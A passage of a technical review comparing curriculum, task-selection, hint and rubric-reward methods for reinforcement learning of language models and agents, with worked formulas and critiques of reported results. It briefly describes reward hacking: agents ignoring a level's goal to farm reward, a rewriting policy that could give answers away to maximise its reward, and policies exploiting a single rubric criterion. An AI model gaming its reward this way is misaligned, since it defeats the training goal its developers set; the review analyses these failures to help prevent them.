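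More recently, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) combined the score with PLR's replay rule in Craftax, a survival game with long chains of goals. A language model writes the new levels, and the agent's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest baseline. Because the levels also changed, the gain can't be attributed to the score alone. Mitsides and colleagues also found that learnability can mislead when an agent ignores a level's intended goal because collecting food and other resources earns more reward. Its success rate then makes the level look too hard. They fixed this with a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the ordinary game.

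### Scoring levels by parameter change

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much it changes the policy. PACE runs the agent on the level, computes a provisional update and measures how far the parameters would move. If θ stands for the parameters and α for the step size, the score is

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

For one small step along the exact gradient, S is the step size times the squared length of the gradient. This is roughly the improvement on the level, as in the earlier argument about reward variance. PACE would then give the half-solved task a positive score and the other three zero, as item information does.

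When the gradient is estimated from a few rollouts, however, the random task still pushes the policy in random directions, as in Foster and colleagues' coin-flip example. The squared lengths of these pushes are positive, so they do not cancel out. If the algorithm subtracts the pass rate from the reward, the average squared push from a single rollout is proportional to p(1 − p). Graves and colleagues recognised this bias in 2017, when they showed that the squared gradient of the loss favours tasks with a noisier loss. Yuan and colleagues present the score as free of errors from value estimates, but such errors can still affect it because the PPO algorithm they use computes its updates from value estimates.

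PACE did well in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. On 12 hand-designed mazes, its average solve rate over the middle half of the results was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the strongest baseline. It also solved 72.3% of mazes much larger than those in training. In Craftax the corresponding average was 0.694, against 0.618 for Robust PLR, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely (0.53 to 0.85 and 0.36 to 0.83). Yuan and colleagues didn't compare PACE with Sampling for Learnability. I'd most like to see that comparison, since both methods aim to fix the same flaw in regret estimates.

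### Matching level difficulty to ability with PERM

*Transferable Curricula through Difficulty Conditioned Generators* (Tio and Varakantham, 2023) applies item response theory directly. Its model, PERM, resembles Rasch's model but uses a normal curve and a continuous reward. When ability equals difficulty, the agent is equally likely to score above or below average. One neural network estimates ability and difficulty from a level's settings and the agent's reward, and another turns a desired difficulty into settings for a new level. After each episode, PERM estimates the agent's ability and generates a level of equal difficulty, which in Rasch's model is also the most informative level.

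PERM reconstructed rewards and settings almost perfectly from its estimates of ability and difficulty, but the network had received the same rewards and settings as inputs. The result therefore shows that the estimates retain this information, not that PERM can predict how an agent will do on a new level. PERM also treats the agent at each moment as a new student who answers one question. One answer isn't enough to separate ability from difficulty, so their common scale depends on what the network infers from the settings of similar levels.

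Tio and Varakantham compared PERM with Robust PLR, PAIRED and random levels. In a moon-landing game with two settings, gravity and wind, PERM produced the best agents, even when they had fitted it beforehand to another agent's training. The results were mixed for a two-legged walker with eight settings. PERM did about as well as Robust PLR on some terrains and about as well as PAIRED on others. The settings fixed only a range for features such as the size of pits, so levels with the same settings could differ in difficulty. Robust PLR avoids this problem because it stores the exact level.

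A follow-up, *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (Tio, Ho and Varakantham, 2023), fitted PERM to 14,506 attempts by one agent at an obstacle game, then used it to teach another agent and human players. Fitting it in advance avoids the early period when an item response model has too little data for choosing levels well. The new agent completed more levels than one trained on random levels. Among the 230 human participants, those trained with PERM needed 5.8 attempts on average to finish a test level, compared with 7.2 after random levels and 8.2 without training.

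Tio and colleagues report that the difference from random levels was significant at the 1% level. But if the groups were equal in size, the published averages and standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.1. Throughout, PERM also gave players harder levels than the random curriculum did, so harder practice alone might explain the benefit. A comparison group given hard levels regardless of ability would have tested this. Neither study compared PERM with learnability or learning progress, so they don't show whether a model of ability and difficulty chooses better levels than a direct estimate of the success rate.

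### The scores compared

| Score | What it needs | What it favours | What misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item information | Calibrated difficulty and discrimination, and an ability estimate | Tasks whose outcome depends strongly on ability | Poor calibration; abilities that the model leaves out |
| Learning progress | Results from at least two times | Tasks on which performance is rising or falling | Noise in both results; old comparisons |
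| PAIRED's regret | A second agent and a trained level designer | Levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't | An antagonist that is too weak or has unusual strengths |
| PLR's prediction error | A value network and the latest attempt | Levels with surprising returns | Random outcomes; a poor value network |
| Positive value loss and MaxMC | A value network; for MaxMC, also the best past return | Levels where the agent can apparently do better | Poor predictions, which can favour solved levels; luck |
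| Exact regret | The best possible return on each level | Levels with the most room for improvement | Regret that the policy can't reduce; levels far beyond its ability |
| Learnability | Several fresh rollouts per level and a success-or-failure reward | Levels that the policy solves about half of the time | Random outcomes; agents that ignore the goal |
| PACE's parameter change | A provisional update for each level | Levels that move the policy furthest | Noisy gradients; errors in value estimates |
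| PERM's matched difficulty | Adjustable level settings and past results | Levels whose difficulty equals the agent's ability | Settings that don't determine difficulty; too little data at the start |

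## Changing the tasks when too few are informative

Selection works only while the pool still contains tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If a policy always solves 70% of a 10,000-task pool and never solves another 28%, even a perfect selection rule has only 200 tasks to choose from, and it repeats them so often that the policy may memorise them. Further training rarely makes the unsolved tasks solvable. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) followed 147 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times in a row. After about 400 steps of GRPO on a larger pool, the model solved roughly 24% of them at least once in eight attempts, and that share had hardly changed by step 1,200.

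When too few tasks are informative, a training system can reveal part of the solution to a hard problem, generate harder versions of a solved one, or have a language model rewrite or invent tasks.

### Fitting success against hint length

In *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, Li and colleagues present SEELE, which adds the first steps of a worked solution to a problem and adjusts the number of steps until the policy succeeds about half the time. They trained on 22,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all eight attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a solution of at most five steps for each problem.

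Every problem gets 32 rollouts, in four rounds of eight. The first round reveals all but the last step, or starts from the hint length that SEELE stored on its previous pass through the data. After each round, SEELE fits a version of the three-parameter model in which a longer hint lowers the difficulty:

f(h) = c + (1 − c)σ(k(h − m))

Here h is the fraction of the solution revealed, c is the floor, k is the steepness and m is the point where success is halfway between the floor and 100%. SEELE finds the h at which f(h) is 0.5 and rounds the hint to a whole number of steps. It steadies the early fits by adding two artificial points, 0% success without a hint and 100% with the whole solution, until it has real measurements there.

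In an invented example, the policy gets seven of eight answers right with four of five steps revealed. Many curves fit this one measurement and the two artificial points almost equally well, so the next hint is partly a guess. SEELE then reveals two steps, and the policy gets one of eight right. The best fit is now c = 0, k ≈ 10 and m ≈ 0.60, so the third round reveals three steps. If the policy gets five of eight right in that round, the point of 50% success moves to about 0.56, and the nearest whole number of steps is still three.

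When the curve is this steep, hints give only coarse control over the success rate on a single problem. With k = 10 and m = 0.5, the two closest hints would give success rates of 27% and 73%. These errors largely cancel across a batch, and Li and colleagues kept average success within two percentage points of most targets after the first epoch.

A problem can also have an intermediate overall success rate but provide no useful signal. SEELE compares each reward with the average over all 32 rollouts, even though the hints differ between rounds. If the policy always succeeds in two rounds and always fails in the other two, the overall rate is 50%. But success then depends only on the length of the hint, so the resulting updates are noise, as in the coin-flip task.

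An ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B separates the effect of hints from that of the fitted curve. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 24.2% |
| Always one step | 24.0% |
| Always two, three or four steps | 31.5–31.7% |
| Random number of steps | 32.1% |
| Straight-line fit | 33.1% |
| SEELE's fitted curve | 34.2% |

Random hints give about eight of the ten points that SEELE gains over GRPO. The comparison also favours hints in general, because a 1.5B model has very few successes to learn from on problems that a 7B model fails to solve. SEELE also trains its policy to imitate the hint text, with a small weight, which may explain some of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, SEELE beat GRPO by only one point.

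### Steering one prefix length for the whole pool

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, controls hints with a single number, the fraction of the reference solution that the policy receives as the start of its answer. The method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, measures the success rate over ten training steps, then adjusts the fraction to bring that rate closer to 50%. With 64 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, each measurement covers 5,120 rollouts, which makes it far more precise than SEELE's measurements, which use eight rollouts each.

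The method chooses the next hint fraction by extending a straight line through the last two measurements to the target success rate of 50%. For example, if lowering the fraction from 0.50 to 0.45 reduced success from 64% to 58%, the line reaches 50% at a fraction of 0.38. The fraction can change by at most 0.05 per adjustment, so it drops only to 0.40. Harder problems get up to 0.15 more than this shared value and easier ones up to 0.15 less, based on four rollouts per problem before training. These offsets never change, so a problem with an inaccurate first estimate keeps a hint of the wrong length. During the last fifth of training, a cap on the fraction falls to zero, which removes all hints.

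On Qwen3-1.7B, AdaPrefix-GRPO reached 48.2% on held-out problems, compared with 30.1% for GRPO with the same training compute. Fixed-length hints reached about 36%, and a controlled common hint length without offsets reached 45.3%. Adaptive control therefore mattered much more here than in SEELE's ablation. The two experiments used different models, data and fixed-hint baselines, so they don't establish how much of the benefit comes from control.

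Beliaev's compute comparison leaves out the calibration, which takes about 37,000 rollouts, compared with about 57,000 for a whole GRPO run. Calibration involves no policy updates, so it would add only about a sixth to the compute if all rollouts were equally long. That increase is too small to explain an 18-point difference when GRPO had already levelled off.

### Whether the skill survives without hints

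All the scores so far come from tests without hints, so at least part of the skill learned with hints carries over. Beliaev's final policy had a success rate of about 17% without hints on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. Plain GRPO also learns to solve some of these problems, but Beliaev gives no comparable figure for it. Skipping the final withdrawal of hints lowered accuracy on the held-out problems from 48.2% to 44.8%, which suggests that most of the skill transfers even if the policy never practises without hints.

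Zhu and Han studied this transfer with 128 of their unsolvable problems. A stronger model wrote the solutions, and the policy saw part of a solution in the prompt but had to write its own answer from the beginning. With a quarter of the solution, it solved 34% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 2% without hints. Even with the whole solution, it solved only 85%.

Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC) stores, for each problem, the maximum number of solution steps it can reveal as a hint. On each visit, it reveals a random number of steps from zero to that maximum. If at least half of the rollouts succeed, the number revealed becomes the new maximum. Otherwise, the maximum stays the same. With a five-step solution, an average of one visit in six has no hint at first. After a success with two steps revealed, one in three has none.

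An earlier method, AdaBack, increases its help again after failures. The share of visits without hints levelled off near 40% with AdaBack and reached about 60% with MFC. The next table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 128 | 39.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 2,000 | 44.3% |
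| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8% |
| MFC | 128 | 47.3% |

Imitating the same solutions helped much less, so copying the stronger model doesn't explain most of the gain. MFC also widened the range of problems the policy could solve at all. With 256 attempts per problem, the policy solved 70% of 90 AIME problems after MFC, compared with 60% after GRPO and 58% before training. MFC used fewer problems but didn't save compute, since both methods trained for 1,200 steps, and it also needs written solutions.

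### Task families with a difficulty setting

Hints help with tasks that are too hard, but they can't make a solved task harder. A program that generates tasks can produce harder ones, and it doesn't need written solutions. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such programs, which they call environments. Each one generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, and checks the answers.

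Each RLVE environment has a whole-number difficulty level. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. PERM's level generator had to learn which settings made a level difficult, whereas RLVE defines its levels so that anyone who can solve the problems at one level can also solve those at the levels below.

RLVE starts training at difficulty level 0 and adds the next level once the policy gets at least 90% of its answers right at the highest level in use, over a minimum number of rollouts. It draws problems evenly from a window of recent levels and drops the lowest when the window is full. The 90% threshold is much higher than SEELE's 50% target. If the window covers four levels, the policy has already reached 90% on three of them, and at a 90% pass rate, 43% of groups of eight are unanimous. RLVE therefore also uses DAPO's filter to discard unanimous groups.

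Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty levels with fixed ones on sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, some groups stayed mixed, but far fewer than with adaptive levels. A fixed range of 0 to 20 did about as well as adaptive levels on test problems from that range, but a developer wouldn't normally know the right range in advance.

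Choosing a fixed range of levels is harder with many environments because their levels don't share a scale. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the highest level in use ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all of them did consistently worse than adapting the levels. This was a weak baseline because it included many levels that no policy had come close to reaching. A separate fixed range for each environment would have been a fairer comparison.

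RLVE also helped a model that had nearly stopped improving on its original data. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had trained on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average on six benchmarks by 0.49 points, while 1,100 GPU-hours with RLVE raised it by 3.37. Much of this gain may come from new kinds of problems rather than adaptive difficulty. In a separate experiment, models did better on 50 unfamiliar environments as the number of training environments grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

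### Rewriting tasks outside the range

Most tasks don't come with a difficulty setting, but a language model can rewrite them to be harder or easier. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' *RLAnything* (2026), a 4B model makes a task harder when the policy's success rate is above 0.8 and easier when it is below 0.2. A second model judges the policy's individual steps, and a summary of the errors it finds guides the rewriting. When a computer-use agent failed every attempt at a task, the new version included tips about its two mistakes. When an agent in a text game succeeded but spent most of its steps searching for the object, the rewrite made the task harder by requiring a rarer object.

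The system keeps a harder version only if its success rate is below the original's but above 0.2. It keeps an easier one only if its success rate is above the original's but below 0.8. With eight rollouts, a version can pass or fail this test by chance. Suppose the policy fails all eight attempts at a task with a true pass rate of 10%, and rewriting the task doesn't change its difficulty. The policy still has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once on the "easier" version, which is enough for the system to replace the original.

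Wang and colleagues measured what rewriting added to a system that already trained the policy and the step-judging model together:

| Setting | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, familiar task types | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Computer use, unfamiliar task types | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Text game, familiar task types | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| Text game, unfamiliar task types | 61.8% | 63.6% |
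| Code, LiveBench | 40.0% | 43.2% |

They also gave a stronger model 16 attempts at each accepted task, and it solved 94 to 97% of them at least once. The rest may have faulty checkers, because the weaker policy had already succeeded at each of them at least once. Checkers also limit what rewriting can change. A new goal in a computer-use task needs a new program to verify it, so Wang and colleagues prepared such variants in advance for 47 of the 230 training tasks.

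Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *CLPO*, have the policy rewrite its own mathematics problems. It simplifies a problem if at most one of four rollouts succeeds, and rewords it if two succeed. The original answer stays in place as the key. The policy then earns a reward for the rewriting itself:

rewriting reward = success rate on the new version − success rate on the original

If rewriting a problem accidentally changes its answer, the success rate usually falls, and the resulting negative reward discourages the error. But a version that gives the answer away can raise the success rate from 0 to 100% and earn the maximum reward, even though the policy learns nothing about solving the problem when every rollout succeeds. Only the rewriting instructions guard against this. Rewarding versions that bring the success rate closer to 50% would remove the incentive.

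On Qwen3-8B, CLPO averaged 72.3% on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.5% for DAPO and 62.0% for GRPO. With equal training time, its lead on three years of AIME problems was only 1.2 to 1.6 points. In their ablation, Zhang and colleagues report that removing the rewriting reward lowered accuracy on code from 60.35% to 45.43%, but they give the same 45.43% for DAPO, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

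### Models that invent tasks

A system can also do without a starting pool. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, alternate between training a challenger, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them. No outside answer key exists, so the solver's most common answer becomes the key. If q is the share of the solver's answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|q − ½|

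*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes a version that asks about images, with a reward of 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.5 when three quarters agree, and 0 when all do. After three rounds of this training, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.8 points on general reasoning benchmarks, and OctoThinker-3B gained 3.7.

The code-writing model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) proposes tasks and solves them, and running the code supplies the correct answers. If the solver's average success rate on a task is s, the proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing when s is 0. This favours harder tasks than R-Zero's formula does. With eight attempts at a task whose pass rate is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

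R-Zero's reward measures agreement, which can differ from accuracy. Suppose the solver gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 50% of the time. The mistake becomes the answer key, the challenger gets the full reward, and the solver's next update reinforces the mistake. An ambiguous question with two equally natural readings also gets the full reward. Running code prevents a common mistake from becoming the answer key, provided the program always gives the same output, but it doesn't show whether a task is worth learning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly objects that R-Zero's formula measures the solver's uncertainty but not whether a question would teach the solver to use tools.

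Neither formula rewards variety. A challenger that finds one question with an ideal success rate can earn the full reward by repeating it with different numbers, so the system needs a separate penalty for repetition. Zeng and colleagues had related difficulties in 2025 when they asked leading language models to write environments for RLVE. The models struggled to produce unambiguous instructions, valid and varied problems, and checkers that could handle unexpected answers, so people engineered all 400 environments. Current models may do better.

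Examiners who generate test items automatically, such as by putting new numbers into a template, face the same risks. They usually calibrate new items in trials where the answers don't count. A proposer's reward comes from one solver at one level of ability, so it reflects difficulty but doesn't measure discrimination. Adding a weaker and a stronger model would help, as it would with a fixed pool. The stronger model should succeed more often on a sound question, while all three would succeed about equally often on an ambiguous question with an arbitrary key. This check needs a key that doesn't come from the solver's own vote. Among these systems, RLAnything comes closest to a calibration trial with its test using a stronger model, but that test took place after training and didn't determine which tasks to keep.

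All these designs also depend on answers that a program or a vote can check. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended tasks by training a judge alongside the challenger and the solver.

### Getting signal from solved tasks

A system can also keep solved tasks and change how the policy learns from them. RL-ZVP, which Zhu and Han mention as an alternative to filtering, gives zero-variance groups an advantage based on entropy, a measure of how unsure the policy was when it chose each token. When all answers are correct, RL-ZVP reinforces the uncertain choices most. This produces an update where GRPO produces none, but the rewards still don't show which correct answer was better. The method assumes that uncertain choices matter most, but a lucky guess also involves uncertain choices.

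Failure-prefix conditioning instead uses the rare mistakes on tasks that the policy nearly always solves. At a pass rate of 97%, about one rollout in 33 fails. The system saves a failed attempt, cuts it off at a point from which the policy recovers about half of the time, and starts new rollouts there. The wrong beginning makes an easy task harder, which is the reverse of giving the policy a correct beginning on a hard task. Some of the new rollouts succeed and others fail, and the existing answer key still works for grading them. They teach the policy to recover from its own errors, which may be less useful than learning to solve new kinds of problems. The method also needs at least one failed attempt, so it can't use tasks that the policy always solves.

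## Graded rewards and rubrics

Most of the methods described so far rely on a reward of 0 or 1, but medical advice, research reports and short stories have no single answer that a program can check. Developers often grade such answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one task, such as whether medical advice mentions a drug's side effects. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets. The rubric's author assigns points to each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the answer earns.

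Identical rewards are much rarer when answers are graded by rubric points. With 0-or-1 rewards, two answers to the same task get the same reward at least half the time, even at a pass rate of 50%. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, graded groups of eight answers with rubric points and found that only 5.8% of pairs tied on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions. But 60% of pairs still tied on another science dataset, where answers rarely differed on more than a few criteria.

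Partial credit also helps when full success is rare. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, trained a 4B model to answer questions about images. Rewarding only answers that met every required criterion moved its rubric score from 42.6% to 42.8%. Rewarding the total points instead raised it to 47.1%.

### Saturated criteria and noisy verdicts

A criterion that every answer in a group meets adds the same amount to every reward, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. A criterion that no answer meets has no effect either. Tyagi and colleagues checked this on 1,300 prompts with two models before training them. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every answer, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. The points that the rubric's author gave each criterion didn't predict which criteria would be useful, and about half of those with the most points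 gave no signal.

The differences that remain may be judging errors. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.71. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. If the extra 0.01 came from one mistaken verdict, that mistake causes a full-sized policy update. Yazdani and colleagues had a judge grade the same answers three times. Any two of its verdicts on a criterion agreed about 95% of the time, but only 71% of the pairs of answers with different rewards kept their order when regraded.

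Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, collect five verdicts on each criterion for each answer. If a share φ of the variance in single verdicts comes from real differences between answers, the corresponding share for an average of K verdicts is

Kφ/(1 + (K − 1)φ)

At φ = 0.2, real differences account for 20% of the variance in one verdict and 56% of the variance in an average of five. RAR² drops a criterion from the training reward unless it is sufficiently probable that this share is at least half. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, more than 40% of the criterion signals were unstable. Across five test sets, RAR² raised the average score of a 4B model from 30.6% to 33.7% and that of a 30B model from 43.9% to 47.5%. The baseline also averaged five verdicts, so the gain comes from dropping criteria.

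A judge's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%.

### Equal totals for different answers

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has two criteria worth five points each. One is for warning about side effects, and the other is for giving the correct dose. Answer X meets only the first criterion, and answer Y meets only the second. Both earn half of the points, so the reward favors neither.

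Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), can separate them. It treats each answer as a test-taker and each criterion as an item with its own difficulty b and discrimination a. The probability that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The reward is the most probable z given all the verdicts, with the same starting assumption as in the adaptive test worked by hand earlier (a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

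At that value, the pulls from the met criteria, the missed criteria and the starting assumption balance. Let u = a(z − b), and let φ now stand for the normal density. Each met criterion pulls the estimate up by a·φ(u)/P, and each missed one pulls it down by a·φ(u)/(1 − P), so meeting a criterion that has a 10% chance of being met pulls nine times as hard as missing it. The starting assumption pulls the estimate towards 0 by the size of z.

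Let the warning have difficulty 0 and the dose difficulty 2, both with a discrimination of 1. For answer X, the estimate settles at 0.43, where the warning's upward pull of 0.55 balances 0.12 from the missing dose and 0.43 from the starting assumption. Answer Y gets more because it met the harder criterion. If the dose criterion had a discrimination of only 0.5, the order would reverse:

| Answer | Warning | Dose | Share of points | RRT reward, dose a = 1 | RRT reward, dose a = 0.5 |
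|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | met | missed | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Y | missed | met | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.02 |

The result also depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, the ranking depends only on the total discrimination of the met criteria, so X and Y would tie when both discriminations are 1. Yazdani and colleagues chose the normal curve so that difficulty would matter. In a test on medical questions with all discriminations set to 1, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs that met equally many criteria, while the logistic curve separated none. Yet the two curves fitted the medical verdicts almost equally well, scoring 80.6% and 80.5% on a measure of how well they rank verdicts. Many of the new distinctions therefore come from an assumption for which the data provide little evidence either way.

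A new task comes with new criteria, so RRT can't calibrate them in advance as examiners do. Instead, a small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the task and the criterion. After every training step, the system holds the estimated qualities fixed and adjusts the network to make the latest verdicts more probable. The predicted difficulties match the observed ones only roughly, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48.

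### Deciding which criteria to judge

The same model can reduce the number of verdicts. RRT chooses criteria as an adaptive test chooses questions, except that it adds up each criterion's information over all the answers in the group. The judge grades every answer on the criterion with the highest total, and RRT repeats this until it reaches its budget. If three answers have estimated qualities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a criterion with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has a total of 1.80, while one with difficulty 3 has a total of 0.07 because all three answers will almost certainly fail to meet it.

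On answers from trained policies, this rule could skip 21% of the criteria before the correlation between its advantages and the full rubric's fell below 95%, while random selection could skip 10%. In training, judging half of the criteria cut the time per step by 24 to 29%, because judging took longer than generating the answers. The resulting policy earned 73.9% of the author's points, compared with 73.2% when RRT used a random half and 75.2% when it used the full rubric.

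### Whether criteria measure one quality

RRT assumes that a higher-quality answer is more likely to meet each criterion. A rubric that asks for both brevity and a complete list of side effects breaks this assumption, because a more complete answer is usually longer. RRT requires every discrimination to be positive, so it can't represent this trade-off.

Yazdani and colleagues report that a single quality explains 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, but this dependence was weak, with an average correlation of only 0.04 to 0.12. They also used their single-quality model to predict one verdict from an answer's other verdicts. For ranking answers on a given criterion, the model did no better than the share of other criteria met. Across all criteria together it did much better (79.5% against 69.3%, where 50% is chance), but almost all of this gain came from knowing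 which criteria are hard, since setting every discrimination to 1 still gave 79.4%.

### Results of RRT

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each of four datasets, with eight answers per task and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows averages over the four test sets. POW3R is Tyagi and colleagues' method, which the next part explains.

| Training reward | Criteria met | Author's points earned |
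|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Share of points | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| RRT, network fixed | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| RRT, network updated | 75.1% | 75.5% |

RRT's gains on the medical and science datasets were largest on criteria that the untrained model often missed. But each result comes from a single training run, and the other two models didn't show the same advantage. Qwen3.5-2B met 59.2% of the criteria when trained with RRT and 59.4% with the points reward, while Llama-3.1-8B met 53.8% and 53.7%. RRT did lead to shorter answers in every case. With Qwen3.5-2B, typical answer length grew by 22% during training with RRT and by 134% with the points reward.

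### Changing the weights as the policy improves

POW3R multiplies the points that the rubric's author assigned to each criterion by a factor that depends on how much the latest answers differed on that criterion. The factor stays between 0.67 and 1.5 and moves a fifth of the way to its new target after each pass through the data. If every answer meets a criterion, its factor falls from 1 to 0.93 after one pass and 0.88 after two.

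On image questions, the 4B model scored 48.8% with POW3R and 47.9% with the same reward without the changing factors. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7% and 30.5%, respectively. Yazdani et al. and Yin et al. both used POW3R as a baseline and found that it beat fixed points by about one to two percentage points on average.

The reason for the gain is less clear. Tyagi and colleagues point out that POW3R spreads the rewards in a group 25 to 37% further apart, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change in overall spread. The factors can therefore matter only by changing the balance between the criteria that distinguish answers, and they changed it modestly, with a standard deviation below 0.1 within each category. POW3R was also already ahead at step 83, although its reward is identical to that of the version without factors until the first pass through the training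 tasks ends. With 8,000 tasks and the listed batch settings, one pass would take at least 250 steps, so either the batches were larger than listed or something other than the factors produced the early lead.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) instead shifts weight towards the criteria with the most room for improvement. It estimates how fully the best answers in a group satisfy each criterion (a fraction s) and multiplies that criterion's weight by roughly (1 − s)². A criterion at 50% gets 25 times the factor of one at 90%. Unlike POW3R's factor, which is largest when half of the answers meet a criterion, this one keeps growing as the criterion gets harder. On three models, the better of two versions beat the best fixed weighting by 1.4 to 2.5 points, averaged across six benchmarks.

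### Adding criteria in stages

RcRL, the method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, whether or not the policy has mastered the earlier ones. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the others share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/8 each.

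The timetable comes from an experiment that trained each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on the criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell as the policy began to exploit the criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. Changing the rubric gives the policy less time to overfit to it.

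RcRL also replaces absolute scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The average reward can't saturate, but it can't be used to track progress either, as with the flat reward in a curriculum that holds success at 50%. Eight answers require 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 for a rubric with 13 criteria, while absolute scoring would need 104 verdicts.

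The next table separates the two changes for Qwen3-4B. The win rate is against the untrained model on FictionBench, a test of story writing.

| Criteria | Scoring | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the start | Absolute | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All from the start | Pairwise | 69.6% | – |
| In stages | Absolute | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| In stages | Pairwise | 73.9% | 14.6% |

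Comparing answers accounts for most of the gain in story writing, while training in stages accounts for most of the gain in medical advice. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score a medical criterion reliably without a second answer to compare, whereas story criteria are more subjective. Three random orderings of the story criteria gave win rates of 74 to 81% on FictionBench, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on moving from easy criteria to hard ones. Three human annotators, who each judged 500 pairs of stories, preferred RcRL's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

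Other systems write new criteria during training. Tyagi and colleagues cite one that derives them from comparisons between pairs of answers, and another, DR Tulu, whose rubrics for long research reports evolve together with the policy. Such systems could replace saturated criteria instead of only reducing their weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) first improves the rubric generator and then keeps the rubrics fixed, so it doesn't address criteria that saturate later. Training on its rubrics for 2,000 user queries gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric generators.

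### What the rubric's author valued

Changing the weights may also change the goal. The author assigns points by how much each criterion should matter, which can differ from its discrimination, or how well it separates the current answers. DIVA, another method that Yazdani and colleagues tested, weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts instead of its points. If seven of eight answers include a vital safety warning, DIVA gives that criterion less than half the weight of a stylistic one that four of eight meet. Training with DIVA earned 73.1% of the author's points on average, compared with 73.8% for training on the points directly.

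RRT also leaves the points out of its reward. In the earlier example, it can score the answer with the right dose above the one with the warning, even if the rubric's author considers the warning indispensable. Yazdani and colleagues reply that the expected points total rises with quality under their model, and on Qwen3.5-4B, training with RRT earned more of the author's points than training with the points reward. But their proof assumes that all criteria measure a single quality, so it gives no guarantee when criteria conflict.

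POW3R limits the shift by bounding its factors and keeping the author's points as the starting weights. But it first gives every category of criteria equal weight, so a single criterion about style can count as much as several about accuracy. RAR² lets developers protect criteria that matter for ethical or safety reasons, even if they don't distinguish between answers. All three methods use the full original rubric for evaluation.

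An average score on that rubric can still hide a missing safety warning. Under the rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a criterion is "Essential" if omitting it invalidates the answer, but even with a fixed points total, an answer can make up for that omission with points from other criteria. On the stricter test of meeting every HealthBench criterion, POW3R did best with only one of three models. Developers who reweight a rubric therefore need to track each essential criterion separately.

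## What controlled comparisons show

Task selection usually improves accuracy by only a few percentage points, and a different learning rate or random seed can change it by as much. A comparison has to rule out these other causes before it can show that one selection method is better than another.

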